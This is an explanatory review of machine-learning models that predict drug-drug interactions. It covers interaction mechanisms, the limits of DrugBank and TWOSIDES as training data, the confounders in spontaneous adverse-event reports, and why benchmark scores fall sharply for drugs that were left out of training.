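# Safety and reliability assurance for machine-learning drug-interaction prediction in pharmacovigilance and clinical decision support

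## What do drug-interaction models do, and who relies on them?

A drug–drug interaction occurs when one drug changes the effect or blood level of another drug taken with it. Prescribers try to avoid harmful interactions, and pharmacovigilance teams, who monitor medicines for harm after approval, try to find those nobody has noticed yet. Researchers now offer both groups machine-learning models that learn from recorded interactions, chemical structures or health records and estimate which combinations may harm patients.

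### Two ways for drugs to interact

Pharmacologists sort interactions by mechanism. In a pharmacokinetic interaction, one drug changes how the body absorbs, distributes, breaks down or excretes another, so the level in the blood rises or falls. Many of these interactions involve CYP3A4, an enzyme in the liver and gut that breaks down a large share of common medicines. For example, the antifungal voriconazole blocks CYP3A4, which the body needs to break down the kidney-cancer drug axitinib. A patient on axitinib who starts voriconazole clears the cancer drug more slowly, so its level rises as if the dose had been increased. Doctors sometimes use this effect on purpose. Ritonavir blocks CYP3A4 so strongly that HIV clinicians use it to "boost" other drugs, a benefit that Liverpool researchers helped to recognise, according to the University of Liverpool's *Making combinations of medicines safer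 and better*.

In a pharmacodynamic interaction, two drugs act on the same bodily function, and their effects can add up or cancel out without changing either drug's blood level. A standard example involves the QT interval, the part of a heart tracing in which the main chambers contract and then recover electrically. Sotalol, a drug for irregular heart rhythms, and citalopram, an antidepressant, both lengthen this interval. A patient may tolerate either drug alone, but together they can delay recovery long enough to trigger a dangerous rhythm, even though a blood test would show normal levels of each.

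The two types are about equally common in DrugBank, a large drug database. *ColdDDI* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) classified 565,731 interacting pairs from the database as roughly 52% pharmacokinetic and 48% pharmacodynamic. It also found that DrugBank lists an enzyme, transporter or target that could link the two drugs for 57% of the pharmacokinetic pairs and about 8% of the pharmacodynamic pairs. A model can therefore often use a link such as CYP3A4 when one drug changes another's level, but it usually has no such link when the drugs' effects add up.

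Many interactions make no noticeable difference to the patient. According to the review *Machine learning-based drug-drug interaction prediction* (2025), the dangerous ones tend to involve drugs with a narrow therapeutic window, meaning a small gap between an effective dose and a harmful one.

### How common the risk is

The best recent US figures on risky drug combinations come from a study of nearly 5,000 adults aged 62 to 85, published in *JAMA* in September 2026 and summarised in *Older Americans Are Taking More Medications* (Millman, 2026). In 2021–23, 22.3% were taking a combination with a potentially major interaction, down from 25.7% in 2015–16. Over the same period, polypharmacy, defined as taking five or more prescription medicines at once, rose from 31% to 35.7%. Antidepressants, statins and antiplatelet drugs (which make blood less likely to clot) appeared most often in the risky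 combinations.

That 22.3% is the share of people taking such a combination, not the share harmed by one, and it depends heavily on the definition of "major". An earlier abstract by members of the same team, *Trends in Drug-Drug Interactions Among US Older Adults, 2015-2016 vs. 2021-2023* (Qato, Ondanat Veetil and Wilder, 2024), included only combinations that doctors should never or generally not prescribe, according to the commercial database Micromedex. Its figures for the same two periods were 12.3% and 10.8%, about half as high. The samples also differ, but the definition probably explains most of the gap.

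The number of possible drug combinations grows much faster than the number of drugs a patient takes. A patient on five drugs has 10 possible pairs, while a patient on ten has 45 pairs (10 × 9 ÷ 2) and 120 triples (10 × 9 × 8 ÷ 6). Nobody can test every combination in people. The 1,900 approved drugs in Liang and colleagues' collection make 1.8 million pairs and more than a billion triples. Disharoon, Pasupuleti and colleagues (2026), in *InfoMedex*, note that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) acknowledges in its guidance that formal studies can cover only a limited subset of the combinations that matter.

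### What prescribing software already does

For decades, prescribing software has checked for drug interactions without machine learning, using a curated database. Experts read trials, product labels and case reports, write a rule for each combination they judge important, and grade its severity. The software raises an alert when both drugs in a rule appear on one patient's list. Any learned model has to improve on this system, which has the advantage that a pharmacist who doubts an alert can look up the reason for it.

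Rules built on known interactions cannot detect unreported ones, which is the main argument for learned models in the systematic review *Graph-based deep learning for drug-drug interaction prediction*. The rules also mostly ignore the patient. *Closing the loop* (Spanakis, De Pauw and colleagues, 2026) criticizes interaction checkers for often leaving out age, organ failure and the accumulation of several moderate risks. A combination graded "moderate" may be harmless in one patient and dangerous in a frail one who takes three other moderate combinations.

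Learned models could fill both gaps, but so far they have done more about the first. Spanakis and colleagues note that many computational models detect or classify interactions without indicating whether they matter clinically, and that many have been only partially validated in real-world settings.

### Three kinds of model

A pair-level model estimates whether two drugs interact, or in what way, without any information about the patient. Disharoon and colleagues' InfoMedex is a current example. It takes the chemical structure of each drug, written as a line of text, and a list of the drugs' biological targets. It outputs 168 probabilities, one for each type of interaction, such as "drug B reduces the metabolism of drug A". Scrambling the targets made no significant difference to its scores, so its predictions seem to depend almost entirely on the structures.

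The worked example in *MARD* (2026), another pair-level model, shows what information such a model receives, in this case for voriconazole and axitinib. The input marked voriconazole as a CYP3A4 blocker and axitinib as a drug that CYP3A4 breaks down. It also included four similarity scores, all low, and five retrieved pairs with known answers, each combining voriconazole with another cancer drug of axitinib's general class. The output gave the type of interaction (pharmacokinetic, through metabolism), the direction (voriconazole slows the breakdown of axitinib) and a confidence of 0.85. The answer is right, but a pharmacist given the same five pairs would also have reached it.

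Anyone using a pair-level model needs to check whether it predicts if two drugs interact or only how they interact. Disharoon and colleagues kept only pairs with at least one recorded interaction, so InfoMedex was trained to distinguish types of interaction and never saw a pair without one. *DDI-HierPred* (Ouassaf and Alhatlani, 2026) offers a web tool that first looks a pair up among documented interactions and then runs its model. The model classifies every pair as "pharmacokinetic" or "pharmacodynamic" and has no category for drugs that don't interact. Liang and colleagues did test whether models could predict if two drugs interact, but their negative examples were unrecorded pairs, which nobody has shown to be safe.

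A patient-level model estimates one person's risk of drug harm from their health record. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Predicting Adverse Drug Events in Older Adults*, built three versions from the records of 7,505 outpatients aged 65 or over at a Korean hospital. The models used age, sex, weight for height, diagnoses, blood results such as sodium and kidney function, and the number of medicines to predict the risk of an adverse drug event within 90 days, which 366 of the patients had. The number of medicines was the most influential input, which makes sense because events rose from 2.4% among people on four medicines or fewer to 12.5% among people on ten or more. Because the inputs don't include which medicines a patient takes, the model can identify a patient who should have a medication review but not the combination at fault.

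Other patient-level models each focus on one harm. The scoping review *Towards a prescribing monitoring system for medication safety evaluation* counted 28 outcomes across the published models, with kidney injury, low blood sugar and QT prolongation among the most frequent.

A signal-detection model searches reports or health records for drug combinations that may cause harm. These models are needed because trials before approval are usually too small to reveal interactions. Much of the data comes from spontaneous reports of suspected side effects, which clinicians, patients or manufacturers send to a regulator or company. Cappello, Oster and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning models for adverse drug reaction prediction*, describe this system as reactive, with serious under-reporting, since a report is made only if someone is harmed, the drug is suspected and a form is filed.

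*Comparative thromboembolic risk and polypharmacy-related drug–drug interaction signals among antidiabetic medications* shows the usual procedure. The study uses a statistic called omega to search the FDA's report database for interactions between diabetes drugs and the 50 other drugs that appear in it most often. Omega compares the number of reports that name both drugs and the side effect with the number expected if the drugs did not interact. It adds a half to each number, divides the first by the second, and takes the logarithm. The added half matters for rare events. A single report where 0.1 would be expected gives a raw ratio of 10, but with the halves added the ratio is 1.5 ÷ 0.6, or 2.5.

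The output is a lead to follow up, and a large number can have an explanation other than an interaction. In *A multi-database pharmacovigilance study reveals distinctive immunosuppressive and opportunistic infection disproportionality signals*, the proportion of reports mentioning a shortage of all blood cells was about 13 times as high for bevacizumab plus temozolomide, two brain cancer drugs, as for bevacizumab alone. Temozolomide is a chemotherapy drug that lowers blood counts by itself, so much of that difference can be explained without an interaction. The researchers treat their interaction findings as hypotheses.

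Machine learning is now entering this work. In October 2025 the UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), announced a project that uses AI to search anonymised National Health Service records for harmful drug combinations, starting with heart and circulation medicines. According to the MHRA's *Side effects from drug interactions to be predicted by AI* (2025), the project then tests any signals it finds in laboratory models of human drug metabolism and should produce a tool for doctors.

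### Two users with different problems

A prescriber has a few seconds, with the patient in the room, to decide whether to add a drug at a given dose. False alarms take up attention, and clinicians who see too many learn to click past them. A missed interaction can affect the patient the same evening. If the software checks for interactions and shows no alert, prescribers naturally assume the combination is safe. When it isn't, this false reassurance is the hardest failure to notice because nothing appears on the screen.

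A pharmacovigilance team works over weeks and has too few people to investigate every drug combination on its long list of candidates. It must choose which ones to pursue through case reports, health records or laboratory work. A false lead wastes some days of analysts' time, while a missed interaction leaves patients exposed until enough reports build up. Because a flag goes through several checks before it changes how doctors prescribe, a model that is wrong more often than right may still be useful if it ranks the true interactions near the top of the list. In prescribing software, the same model would be a nuisance because most of its alerts would be false.

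Developers do not always say who their model is for. *AIM-DDI* (2026), a pair-level method, is unusually clear. It lists drug development, pharmacovigilance and ranking candidates for expert review as uses, rules out replacing clinical judgement, and warns that the method may miss harmful interactions. Ouassaf and Alhatlani likewise describe their tool as a research platform. Disharoon and colleagues hope to support "precision prescribing", a much more ambitious goal for a model that uses no information about the patient.

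### Reading the scores

The same few measures appear in nearly every evaluation, and most are calculated from one table of counts. Suppose a model checks 1,000 drug combinations, of which 50 truly interact, and flags 100 as interacting.

| | Truly interacts | Truly harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 890 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of true interactions that the model flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Positive predictive value, or precision, is the share of flags that are true, here 40 of 100, or 40%. Negative predictive value is the share of unflagged combinations that are harmless, here 890 of 900, or 98.9%. Prescribers care about the last two because they measure how often an alert is correct and how far prescribers can trust the absence of one. A model that never flagged anything would already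 have a negative predictive value of 95% here, so 98.9% is less reassuring than it sounds.

All three numbers depend on the threshold the developer sets for a flag. AUROC and AUPRC avoid that choice by measuring how the model ranks cases. AUROC is the chance that a random true case scores higher than a random non-case; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUPRC summarises precision across all levels of recall, and guessing scores the share of true cases, which is 0.05 in the table. The measures can differ widely for the same model. On drug pairs held out at random, InfoMedex reached an AUROC of 0.998 and an AUPRC of 0.857. With the threshold at 0.5, its precision was 0.904 and its sensitivity 0.575, so it missed more than four in ten recorded interactions.

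A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 30 in 100 of the combinations it gives a 30% risk turn out to interact. AUROC and AUPRC do not reflect calibration because they measure only how well a model ranks combinations. If every probability were halved, both would stay the same, but a true 30% risk would appear as 15%. Ouassaf and Alhatlani did not calibrate their model, so they call its outputs confidence scores and warn against reading them as probabilities. The 0.85 for voriconazole and axitinib likewise means an 85% chance only if someone has checked that predictions with that score are right about 85% of the time.

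## How far can the data they learn from be trusted?

All of these scores compare a model's output with recorded answers, which for drug interactions usually come from one of two databases. DrugBank's staff compile interaction statements from labels and literature, while TWOSIDES lists statistical associations that researchers mined from side-effect reports to the FDA. Neither database records how many patients took two drugs together and came to harm, so a model can match either one almost perfectly and still mislead a prescriber.

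### DrugBank: sentences that curators write

According to DrugBank's *Your Guide to Quality Drug Data*, software searches for new biomedical information, in-house experts verify it and write the entries, and the company then structures them. Each interaction has a citation to a product label, textbook or article, according to DrugBank's *How do I make sure your data is valid/true?*. Both are the company's own accounts, but users can check an entry against its cited source.

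The training data contain much less information than the cited source. DrugBank describes interactions in template sentences, such as "Lovastatin may decrease the excretion rate of Metformin", which give no dose, frequency or size of effect. Liang and colleagues removed the two drug names and used the rest of the sentence as the type of interaction. The pairs are also spread unevenly across templates. Two templates, for slower metabolism and slower excretion, cover 34.6% of the pairs in Liang and colleagues' benchmark, while more than half of the 451 templates they started with occur fewer than ten times each.

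DrugBank lists an interaction for 31% of the 1.8 million possible pairs among the benchmark's 1,900 drugs. Nobody has tested half a million combinations in people, so many entries must come from applying general rules. If a label warns against strong CYP3A4 blockers, for example, a curator can enter a separate interaction for every such blocker. Pharmacists reason the same way, and most of these entries may well be right. But a model that correctly predicts one of them may only have learned which drugs the rule covers.

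Some newer datasets are further removed from the evidence. *OpenDDI* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2025) combines 12 databases into 2.5 million interacting pairs and uses language models to fill in uncertain labels, so some of the answers treated as correct are themselves model output. Liang and colleagues think duplicates inflate the total number of pairs.

### TWOSIDES: how reports become associations

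Nicholas Tatonetti's group, then at Stanford University, released TWOSIDES in 2012. It started from 1,851,171 reports that the FDA had received between early 2004 and early 2009. Simply comparing reports that name a drug with all the others can mislead, because the patients differ in age, illness and other medicines. Researchers using health records usually correct for this by matching patients on these characteristics, but spontaneous reports often omit them.

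The group used the other drugs on a report, and the reasons for prescribing them, to stand in for the missing patient characteristics. For instance, a person whose report lists a cholesterol drug is probably older. Tatonetti states in *Biomedical discovery through data mining and data science* that the method assumes some combination of drugs and indications describes the patient. The method also needs a very large set of reports.

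For a single drug, the matching works like this:

1. Find the other drugs and indications that appear unusually often on reports naming the drug, and keep at most 200 of them.
2. Fit a statistical model that uses only those features to estimate the probability that a report names the drug. This probability is the propensity score. A report can score high without naming the drug if it resembles the reports that do.
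3. Divide the reports that name the drug into 20 bands by score. For each band, draw ten times as many reports with similar scores that do not name it. Discard any band that has no match.
4. For each side effect, divide its share of the reports that name the drug by its share of the matched reports. The result is the proportional reporting ratio.
5. Drop the associations that are not statistically significant.

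For drug pairs, the group used a faster variant of this procedure. It then used OFFSIDES, its companion database for single drugs, to remove any association attributable to one drug of the pair.

Suppose 40 of 1,000 reports that name both drugs mention fainting (4%), and 200 of 10,000 matched reports do (2%). The ratio of the two rates is 2.

The group checked the matching on single drugs, using side effects whose cause was already known. Matching removed 57% of the false associations that came from the patient's illness and 49% of those that came from another drug, a large improvement that still leaves roughly half of them in place. *Database of adverse events associated with drugs and drug combinations* raises the further objection that matching can discard so much data that it increases bias. The database it describes, built with a different statistical test, has about half as many drug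 pairs as TWOSIDES and far fewer associations. The choice of statistical method therefore greatly affects how many "interactions" a model has to learn.

The database also has a strict part and a looser part. The Tatonetti Lab's *Off-label and polypharmacy side effect databases* lists 868,221 associations that neither drug alone can clearly explain, and another 3,782,910 for which the pair merely has a higher score than either drug by itself. Two drugs that both cause nausea could easily end up in the looser part. The two parts total 4,651,131, exactly the number of "known" associations that Jimenez and Paccanaro (2026), in *Robust prediction of drug combination side effects in realistic settings*, count in the version they train on. About four in five of the positive labels therefore come from the looser part.

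These qualifications tend to disappear as other researchers reuse the data. *Label Propagation Prediction of Drug-Drug Interactions Based on Clinical Side Effects* (2015) took all 63,473 pairs in TWOSIDES as its "known set" of interactions. *A comprehensive review of deep learning-based approaches for drug–drug interaction prediction* describes the database as including clinical trials, although it comes from FDA reports alone. *Data-driven prediction of adverse drug reactions induced by drug-drug interactions* also trained its models on TWOSIDES, but it warns against treating the associations as causal, because most may never have been validated in clinical studies.

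### What the reports get wrong or leave out

Many side effects are never reported to a regulator, and an interaction goes unrecorded unless the reporter lists the second drug. Doctors may report only the events they consider important, or those that follow a new or distrusted drug. A familiar pair of drugs can therefore keep harming patients while generating few reports.

**Publicity.** In 2006 the FDA received more than 18,000 reports linking the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) to heart attacks, although its manufacturer had withdrawn it in 2004. News coverage of the link prompted people to report, which Tatonetti calls "the Vioxx effect", according to Communications of the ACM. A model that learns from report counts cannot distinguish an increase in reports caused by news coverage from one caused by more heart attacks.

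Confounding by indication can make a disease look like a side effect of the drug that treats it. For example, reports often link diabetes drugs to high blood sugar, a symptom of diabetes. Tatonetti's group estimated that drugs often reported with a disease were 80 times as likely as other drugs to show a false association with that disease's effects. The estimate is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 14 to 3,133), but even the low end is a large bias.

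**Confounding by co-prescribed drugs.** A harmless drug can appear to cause the side effects of other drugs that patients take with it. Drugs often taken with rofecoxib, for example, were linked to heart attacks in this way. One estimate put this distortion at about 56-fold. This is a particular problem for interactions, because two drugs that usually appear together in patients who also take a third can look responsible for harm that the third causes. A patient's illness can also create false links. Kidney-transplant patients often receive the antibiotic moxifloxacin, and the reports falsely link it to kidney damage.

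The FDA knows how many reports name both drugs, but not how many people took them together. The 40 reports in the fainting example could come from 10,000 users, which would mean a risk of at least 4 in 1,000, or from 10 million users, which would mean a risk of at least 4 in a million. The reporting ratio is 2 in both cases, although a prescriber would treat the two risks very differently.

According to the Tatonetti Lab's *NSIDES project*, the later release of TWOSIDES is calculated from a grid that marks only which drugs each report names. The calculation therefore ignores how much of a drug the patient took, for how long and in what form, and many interactions depend on these details. One result suggests how much information this loses. When the group checked interactions between drug classes against hospital records, the 47 that passed included one with ciprofloxacin on both sides, as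 an antibiotic for the whole body and as a treatment for eyes and ears.

The matching in TWOSIDES reduces the two kinds of confounding. It cannot recover reports that nobody filed or doses that never entered the calculation.

### Why an unrecorded pair is not a safe pair

To learn to recognize drug pairs that interact, a model usually also needs examples of pairs that don't. Databases record interactions but not pairs shown to be safe, so developers label unrecorded pairs "no interaction". Liang and colleagues, for example, drew one such pair for every recorded interaction.

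Two versions of TWOSIDES show how many such labels can change. Jimenez and Paccanaro compared the original version, which covers reports up to 2009, with a later one that runs to 2014. The 2009 version has 63,473 drug pairs and 1,318 side effects, which allow 83,657,414 possible associations. It left 79,006,283 of these unrecorded, and the later version recorded 3,642,690 of those.

The 2009 version held 4.65 million associations, and the list for these pairs grew by 78% in five years. The additions made up 4.6% of the associations that were unrecorded in 2009. A model that had correctly predicted all of them that year would have had 3.6 million correct predictions counted as false alarms. Jimenez and Paccanaro's test scores models on predicting those additions. It is much harder than the usual test, and scores fall sharply.

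Some of the additions may reflect a change in the calculation rather than new evidence, because the Tatonetti Lab recalculated the later release from 4,694,086 reports. The release also contains associations with a reporting ratio below 1, meaning that reports naming the pair mention the side effect less often than the comparison reports, so anyone who uses it for labels needs to set a cut-off. An association recorded in 2014 is still only a statistical link, and some of the 75 million associations that remained unrecorded are probably real. The 4.6% is therefore not an estimate of how many unrecorded associations are harmful, but it does show that associations missing from one release can be recorded in a later one.

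A drug can also be missing for technical reasons. In the single-drug part of the later release, the lab kept only the propensity model runs that did better than guessing, so only 2,757 of 3,453 drugs received scores. The other 696 have no associations there, even if they cause side effects.

In the 2009 version of the database, 144,217 pairs of the 645 drugs have no recorded side effect. Jimenez and Paccanaro suggest that the drugs in these pairs are more likely to act on separate biological systems, which makes side effects from the combination very unlikely. That is probably true of many pairs, but a pair that hardly anyone takes also produces no reports, and the database does not show which explanation applies. Some of the 144,217 pairs had recorded side effects by 2014.

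DrugBank changes too. Liang and colleagues found that between 0.47% and 3.98% of the unrecorded pairs in datasets drawn from it became recorded interactions in later datasets, depending on the versions compared. They consider this modest, but their comparison stops at version 5.1.4, while their benchmark uses 5.1.13. DeepDDI, a widely used older dataset, drew about 192,000 pairs among 1,710 drugs from version 5.0, or 13% of the possible pairs, compared with 31% in Liang and colleagues' benchmark. The two teams filtered the data differently, so the gap is only a rough guide, but it suggests that many more unrecorded pairs have since been recorded than the early versions would indicate.

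Treating blanks as safe also biases a model towards low scores for rarely used drugs. Jimenez and Paccanaro's model, DCSE, has separate terms for how strongly each drug pair and each side effect tends to attract associations. These terms closely follow how often the pair or side effect appears in the training data. This helps the model predict which associations will enter the database next, because drugs with many reports collect more. But it also lowers the scores of new drugs with few reports, for which prescribers have the least other information.

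Drug pairs with a low reporting ratio are better negative examples than pairs with no record. *Machine learning liver-injuring drug interactions with non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs)* used associations with a reporting ratio below 1 as negative controls and those with a ratio of 5 or more as positive controls. A low ratio means that people reported on the pair and mentioned liver injury less often than expected, though it has all the weaknesses of the underlying reports.

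### Reference databases disagree

Interaction databases differ even in size, so they cannot be treated as records of settled fact. Liang and colleagues report that DDInter, which clinical pharmacists curate, holds about 237,000 pairs among 1,972 drugs, while their selection from DrugBank has more than twice as many pairs among slightly fewer drugs.

In 2025, pharmacy researchers in India and the United Arab Emirates looked up 150 interacting drug pairs in three databases. They selected the pairs, each including a drug for high blood pressure or diabetes, from textbooks, guidelines and published studies. They accepted only interactions with evidence in humans, and a panel of five experts reviewed the selection. Lexicomp, a subscription database that many hospitals use, listed an interaction for 105 of the pairs, Drugs.com for 117 and DrugBank for 122.

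The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two sources agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. On whether an interaction exists, they report these values:

| Databases compared | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Lexicomp and Drugs.com | 0.52 |
| Lexicomp and DrugBank | 0.61 |
| Drugs.com and DrugBank | 0.68 |

For Lexicomp and DrugBank, a kappa of 0.61 corresponds to agreement on about 85% of pairs, compared with about 63% expected by chance. These values need some caution, because others in the same set cannot be right. The chatbot Gemini answered that all 150 pairs interact. A source that always gives the same answer has a kappa of exactly 0 with any other, yet the reported kappa between Gemini and DrugBank is 0.71.

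The sources agreed less on severity. Across all six, kappa was 0.28 overall and only 0.15 for "major" interactions, the category that matters most to prescribers. These figures include the chatbots' answers, so they don't measure agreement among the databases alone. But the databases also disagreed often. For 30 of the 103 pairs that Lexicomp graded as major or moderate, DrugBank gave a grade of minor or listed no interaction. Of the 47 pairs that Lexicomp considered minor or non-interacting, Drugs.com graded 29 as major or moderate.

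The pairs were not a random sample, so agreement might be higher or lower for other pairs. But they involve common drugs with published evidence, on which databases are most likely to agree. A developer who trains a severity model on one database in effect adopts that database's threshold for concern.

### What agreement with a database can show

Jimenez and Paccanaro checked their model's 50 highest-scoring predictions for drug pairs absent from the 2009 data, which covered 20 different pairs. DrugBank lists an interaction for 19 of these pairs and Drugs.com for 8, so the measured accuracy is 95% or 40%, depending on which database is used.

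The 19 matches are still more than chance would produce. DrugBank lists about 31% of the possible pairs in Liang and colleagues' benchmark, so 20 random pairs from there would produce about six. A fairer comparison would use low-scoring pairs of equally well-known drugs, since DrugBank probably has more entries for drugs that people have studied for decades. The check also covered only whether the two drugs interact, not whether they cause the side effect that the model predicted.

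The databases are not fully independent of the reports either. Regulators can add a warning to a product label because of spontaneous reports, and DrugBank's curators then cite the label. A prediction from a model trained on the reports may therefore appear to be confirmed by a statement based on the same reports.

A high score against TWOSIDES therefore means that a model can predict which combinations will stand out in reports to the FDA, and a high score against DrugBank means that it can predict which pairs curators will list. Both abilities help in deciding what to investigate, and Jimenez and Paccanaro recommend using their predictions that way, with pharmacological or clinical validation before anyone draws a causal conclusion. Neither score shows whether patients come to harm, which takes data on people who took both drugs. Tatonetti, Fernald and Altman (2011) used health records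 to check two interactions that they had mined from reports, and the records supported one and contradicted the other.

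## Why do near-perfect test scores fall for new drugs?

A model's score on DrugBank or TWOSIDES also depends on which drug pairs the developer holds back for testing. Most developers choose these pairs at random, which explains much of the gap between an AUROC of 0.99 in an abstract and the performance a prescriber would get from the same model for a drug approved last year.

### What a random pair split lets a model learn

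In a random pair split, the developer randomly sets aside perhaps a tenth of all drug pairs for testing and trains the model on the rest. The test pairs don't appear in the training data, but both drugs in each pair do, usually many times. In ColdDDI, the benchmark from Liang and colleagues, the average drug has about 600 recorded interactions, so more than 500 remain in the training data after the split.

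Seeing a drug in training helps a model predict that drug's other interactions because drugs differ widely in how often they interact. A strong CYP3A4 blocker can interact with hundreds of drugs that the enzyme breaks down, while a vitamin derivative may have fewer than ten recorded interactions. A model can learn each drug's tendency to interact, and score well on unfamiliar pairs, without learning why drugs interact. It can also copy answers between similar drugs. If the training data show an antifungal interacting with two statins, the model can guess that it interacts with a third. Researchers call it leakage when a test rewards a model for using information that it won't have in practice. Splitting drug pairs randomly between training and test data causes leakage in this sense only if users will ask about drugs outside the training data.

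This problem is not new. In *On the robustness of generalization of drug–drug interaction models*, Kpanou, Osseni and colleagues (2021) tested several ways of representing a molecule's structure as model input. The models accurately found missing interactions among known drugs but did poorly on unseen drugs, and the team warned other researchers that random evaluation is biased. Random splits are still common, including in InfoMedex.

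Testing on a random split also does little to show which model is better. Gil-Sorribes and Molina (2025), in *Addressing Model Overcomplexity in Drug-Drug Interaction Prediction with Molecular Fingerprints*, trained a simple network on fingerprints, which record the small structural fragments in a molecule as 2,048 yes-or-no entries. Its AUROC was 0.994 on unseen pairs of known drugs, level with the best published model at 0.992, but fell to 0.863 when one drug in the pair was new and 0.709 when both were. They think the 0.994 is partly due to chemical similarity between the training and test sets, which they measured at 0.967, where 1 means identical fingerprints.

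### Five drugs, three tests

A new-drug test holds out whole drugs instead of pairs. The developer removes every interaction involving the chosen drugs from the training data, then tests the model on pairs that contain one of these drugs or, in a harder version, two.

Suppose a made-up database contains five drugs. Drug A blocks an enzyme that the other four need, so it interacts with all of them. Drugs D and E both lengthen the QT interval, so they interact with each other. The remaining five pairs are harmless. A simple model that uses no pharmacology calculates the share of each drug's training pairs that interact, then scores a pair by averaging the two drugs' shares. If one drug is new, the model uses only the other drug's share.

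| Test | Drugs missing from training | Test pairs that interact | Test pairs that don't | AUROC of the tally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair split | None | A–E | B–C | 1.0 |
| One new drug | E | A–E, D–E | B–E, C–E | 0.75 |
| Two new drugs | C, D, E | D–E | C–D, C–E | 0.5 |

In the random split, all three of A's training pairs interact, compared with one in three for each of B, C and E. The tally scores A–E at 0.67 and B–C at 0.33, which is the right order.

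When E is new, the tally still ranks A–E first because of A's record. But it gives D–E the same score as the harmless B–E and C–E, because nothing in D's record indicates the QT problem. AUROC counts each tie as half a correct ranking, so the result is 0.75.

When C, D and E are all missing from training, only A–B is left. The tally has no entry for any drug in the test, so it gives all three pairs the same score and does no better than guessing. A model could pick out D–E only by using information about what the two drugs do in the body.

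### The same models on all three tests

In October 2026 Liang and colleagues published a full-size version of this exercise. They withheld a random 380 of ColdDDI's 1,900 drugs and trained each model only on pairs among the other 1,520. They then ran all three tests on the same trained model, so that only the novelty of the drugs could change its score. Each test had equal numbers of recorded interactions and unrecorded pairs, and they averaged the results over three random choices of withheld drugs.

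The tests covered eight conventional methods, seven of which appear in the table. DeepDDI compares a drug's structure with the structures of training drugs. SSI-DDI, DSN-DDI and HDN-DDI represent each molecule as a graph of atoms and bonds. EmerGNN, TIGER and MKG-FENN use a knowledge graph, a network linking drugs to their enzymes, transporters and targets. TextDDI uses written descriptions of the drugs.

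| Method | AUROC, both drugs known | AUROC, one new | AUROC, two new | Recall, both known | Recall, two new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDDI | 0.997 | 0.819 | 0.672 | 0.964 | 0.509 |
| TextDDI | 0.996 | 0.786 | 0.658 | 0.971 | 0.497 |
| EmerGNN | 0.980 | 0.799 | 0.707 | 0.939 | 0.619 |
| TIGER | 0.976 | 0.771 | 0.630 | 0.918 | 0.426 |
| DSN-DDI | 0.950 | 0.827 | 0.711 | 0.936 | 0.696 |
| HDN-DDI | 0.853 | 0.736 | 0.645 | 0.789 | 0.589 |
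| SSI-DDI | 0.829 | 0.706 | 0.627 | 0.771 | 0.580 |

DeepDDI misses about one in 28 recorded interactions between known drugs, but about half when both drugs are new. Its 62% accuracy on the test with two new drugs implies that it also flags about a quarter of the pairs with no recorded interaction. DSN-DDI looks better, but its scores varied a lot depending on which drugs were withheld from training.

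Llama-3.2-1B, a small open language model, had the best result with two new drugs, an AUROC of 0.764, but it still missed 35% of the recorded interactions. It had been fine-tuned (trained further) on the same interactions, and its prompt named each drug and listed some of the drug's targets, enzymes and transporters. With known drugs its AUROC was only 0.916, below six of the eight conventional methods, so a developer who looked only at a random pair split would not have chosen it.

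Jin and colleagues found a similar reversal when they withheld 30% of the drugs from training. They tested six methods on predicting the type of interaction. On a standard dataset with 86 types, MKG-FENN scored highest when the drugs were in training (89.6 out of 100) and lowest when they were withheld (41.9). CASTER, which looks for fragments of chemical structure, went from third (87.7) to first (68.5). MKG-FENN also fell from first to last in ColdDDI.

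In ColdDDI, identifying the type of interaction also gets harder when drugs are new. On a subset of 800 drugs, a version of the Llama model choosing among 215 types was right 76% of the time when both drugs were known, 52% when one was new and 34% when both were new.

Even these tests may overestimate how well the models work on new drugs. All 1,900 drugs are already on the market, and "new" means only that a drug's interactions were left out of training. DrugBank still lists the drug's enzymes and targets, and language models may have been trained on text about it. A drug approved last month could have a much less detailed entry.

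### Easy and hard interactions between new drugs

The averages combine two very different groups. Liang and colleagues sorted the recorded interactions by whether DrugBank lists a shared enzyme, transporter or target that could explain them. For example, the anti-clotting drugs bivalirudin and dabigatran share a target because both block the same clotting protein.

Aspirin and warfarin are one of the best-known dangerous combinations in medicine, but they have no recorded link. Both raise the risk of bleeding, through separate mechanisms. Aspirin blocks the COX enzymes, which keeps platelets from clumping, and warfarin reduces the active vitamin K that clotting factors need. Two-thirds of all recorded interactions, including this one, are between drugs with no recorded link.

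This is the recall of the two most link-sensitive models with two new drugs, on the 800-drug subset:

| Kind of interaction | Share of all recorded interactions | Fine-tuned Llama | EmerGNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes a drug's level, shared link on record | 30% | 89% | 78% |
| Changes a drug's level, no link | 23% | 40% | 31% |
| Changes a drug's effect, shared link on record | 4% | 93% | 74% |
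| Changes a drug's effect, no link | 44% | 62% | 44% |

Whether a link is on record matters far more than whether the interaction is pharmacokinetic or pharmacodynamic. The size of the gap is uncertain because it was estimated from three random selections of drugs. For the Llama model, the gap is 40 percentage points (95% confidence interval 14 to 66).

The models do best on interactions that pharmacists can easily find themselves. CYP3A4 alone accounts for 48% of the interactions in the first row, and anyone could find those by checking a list of drugs that block this enzyme against a list of drugs it breaks down. Recall drops for interactions that take more reasoning to identify, such as the one between aspirin and warfarin.

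A missing link might only mean that DrugBank is incomplete. To check, the team added links from three other databases, which moved 38,590 interactions from the "no link" group to the "link" group. Under the slightly looser definition used for this check, the Llama model's gap shrank from 43 to 40 points, so missing DrugBank links explain little of the gap.

They also tested whether the models use the links in their input. They hid parts of the Llama model's input without retraining it. Replacing the shared enzymes, transporters and targets with a placeholder cut its AUROC by 0.08 for pharmacokinetic interactions with a link and hardly changed it for those without one. Hiding the drug names lowered AUROC mainly for interactions without a link. The model relied on drug names when there was no link, which would help least with a drug whose name is new.

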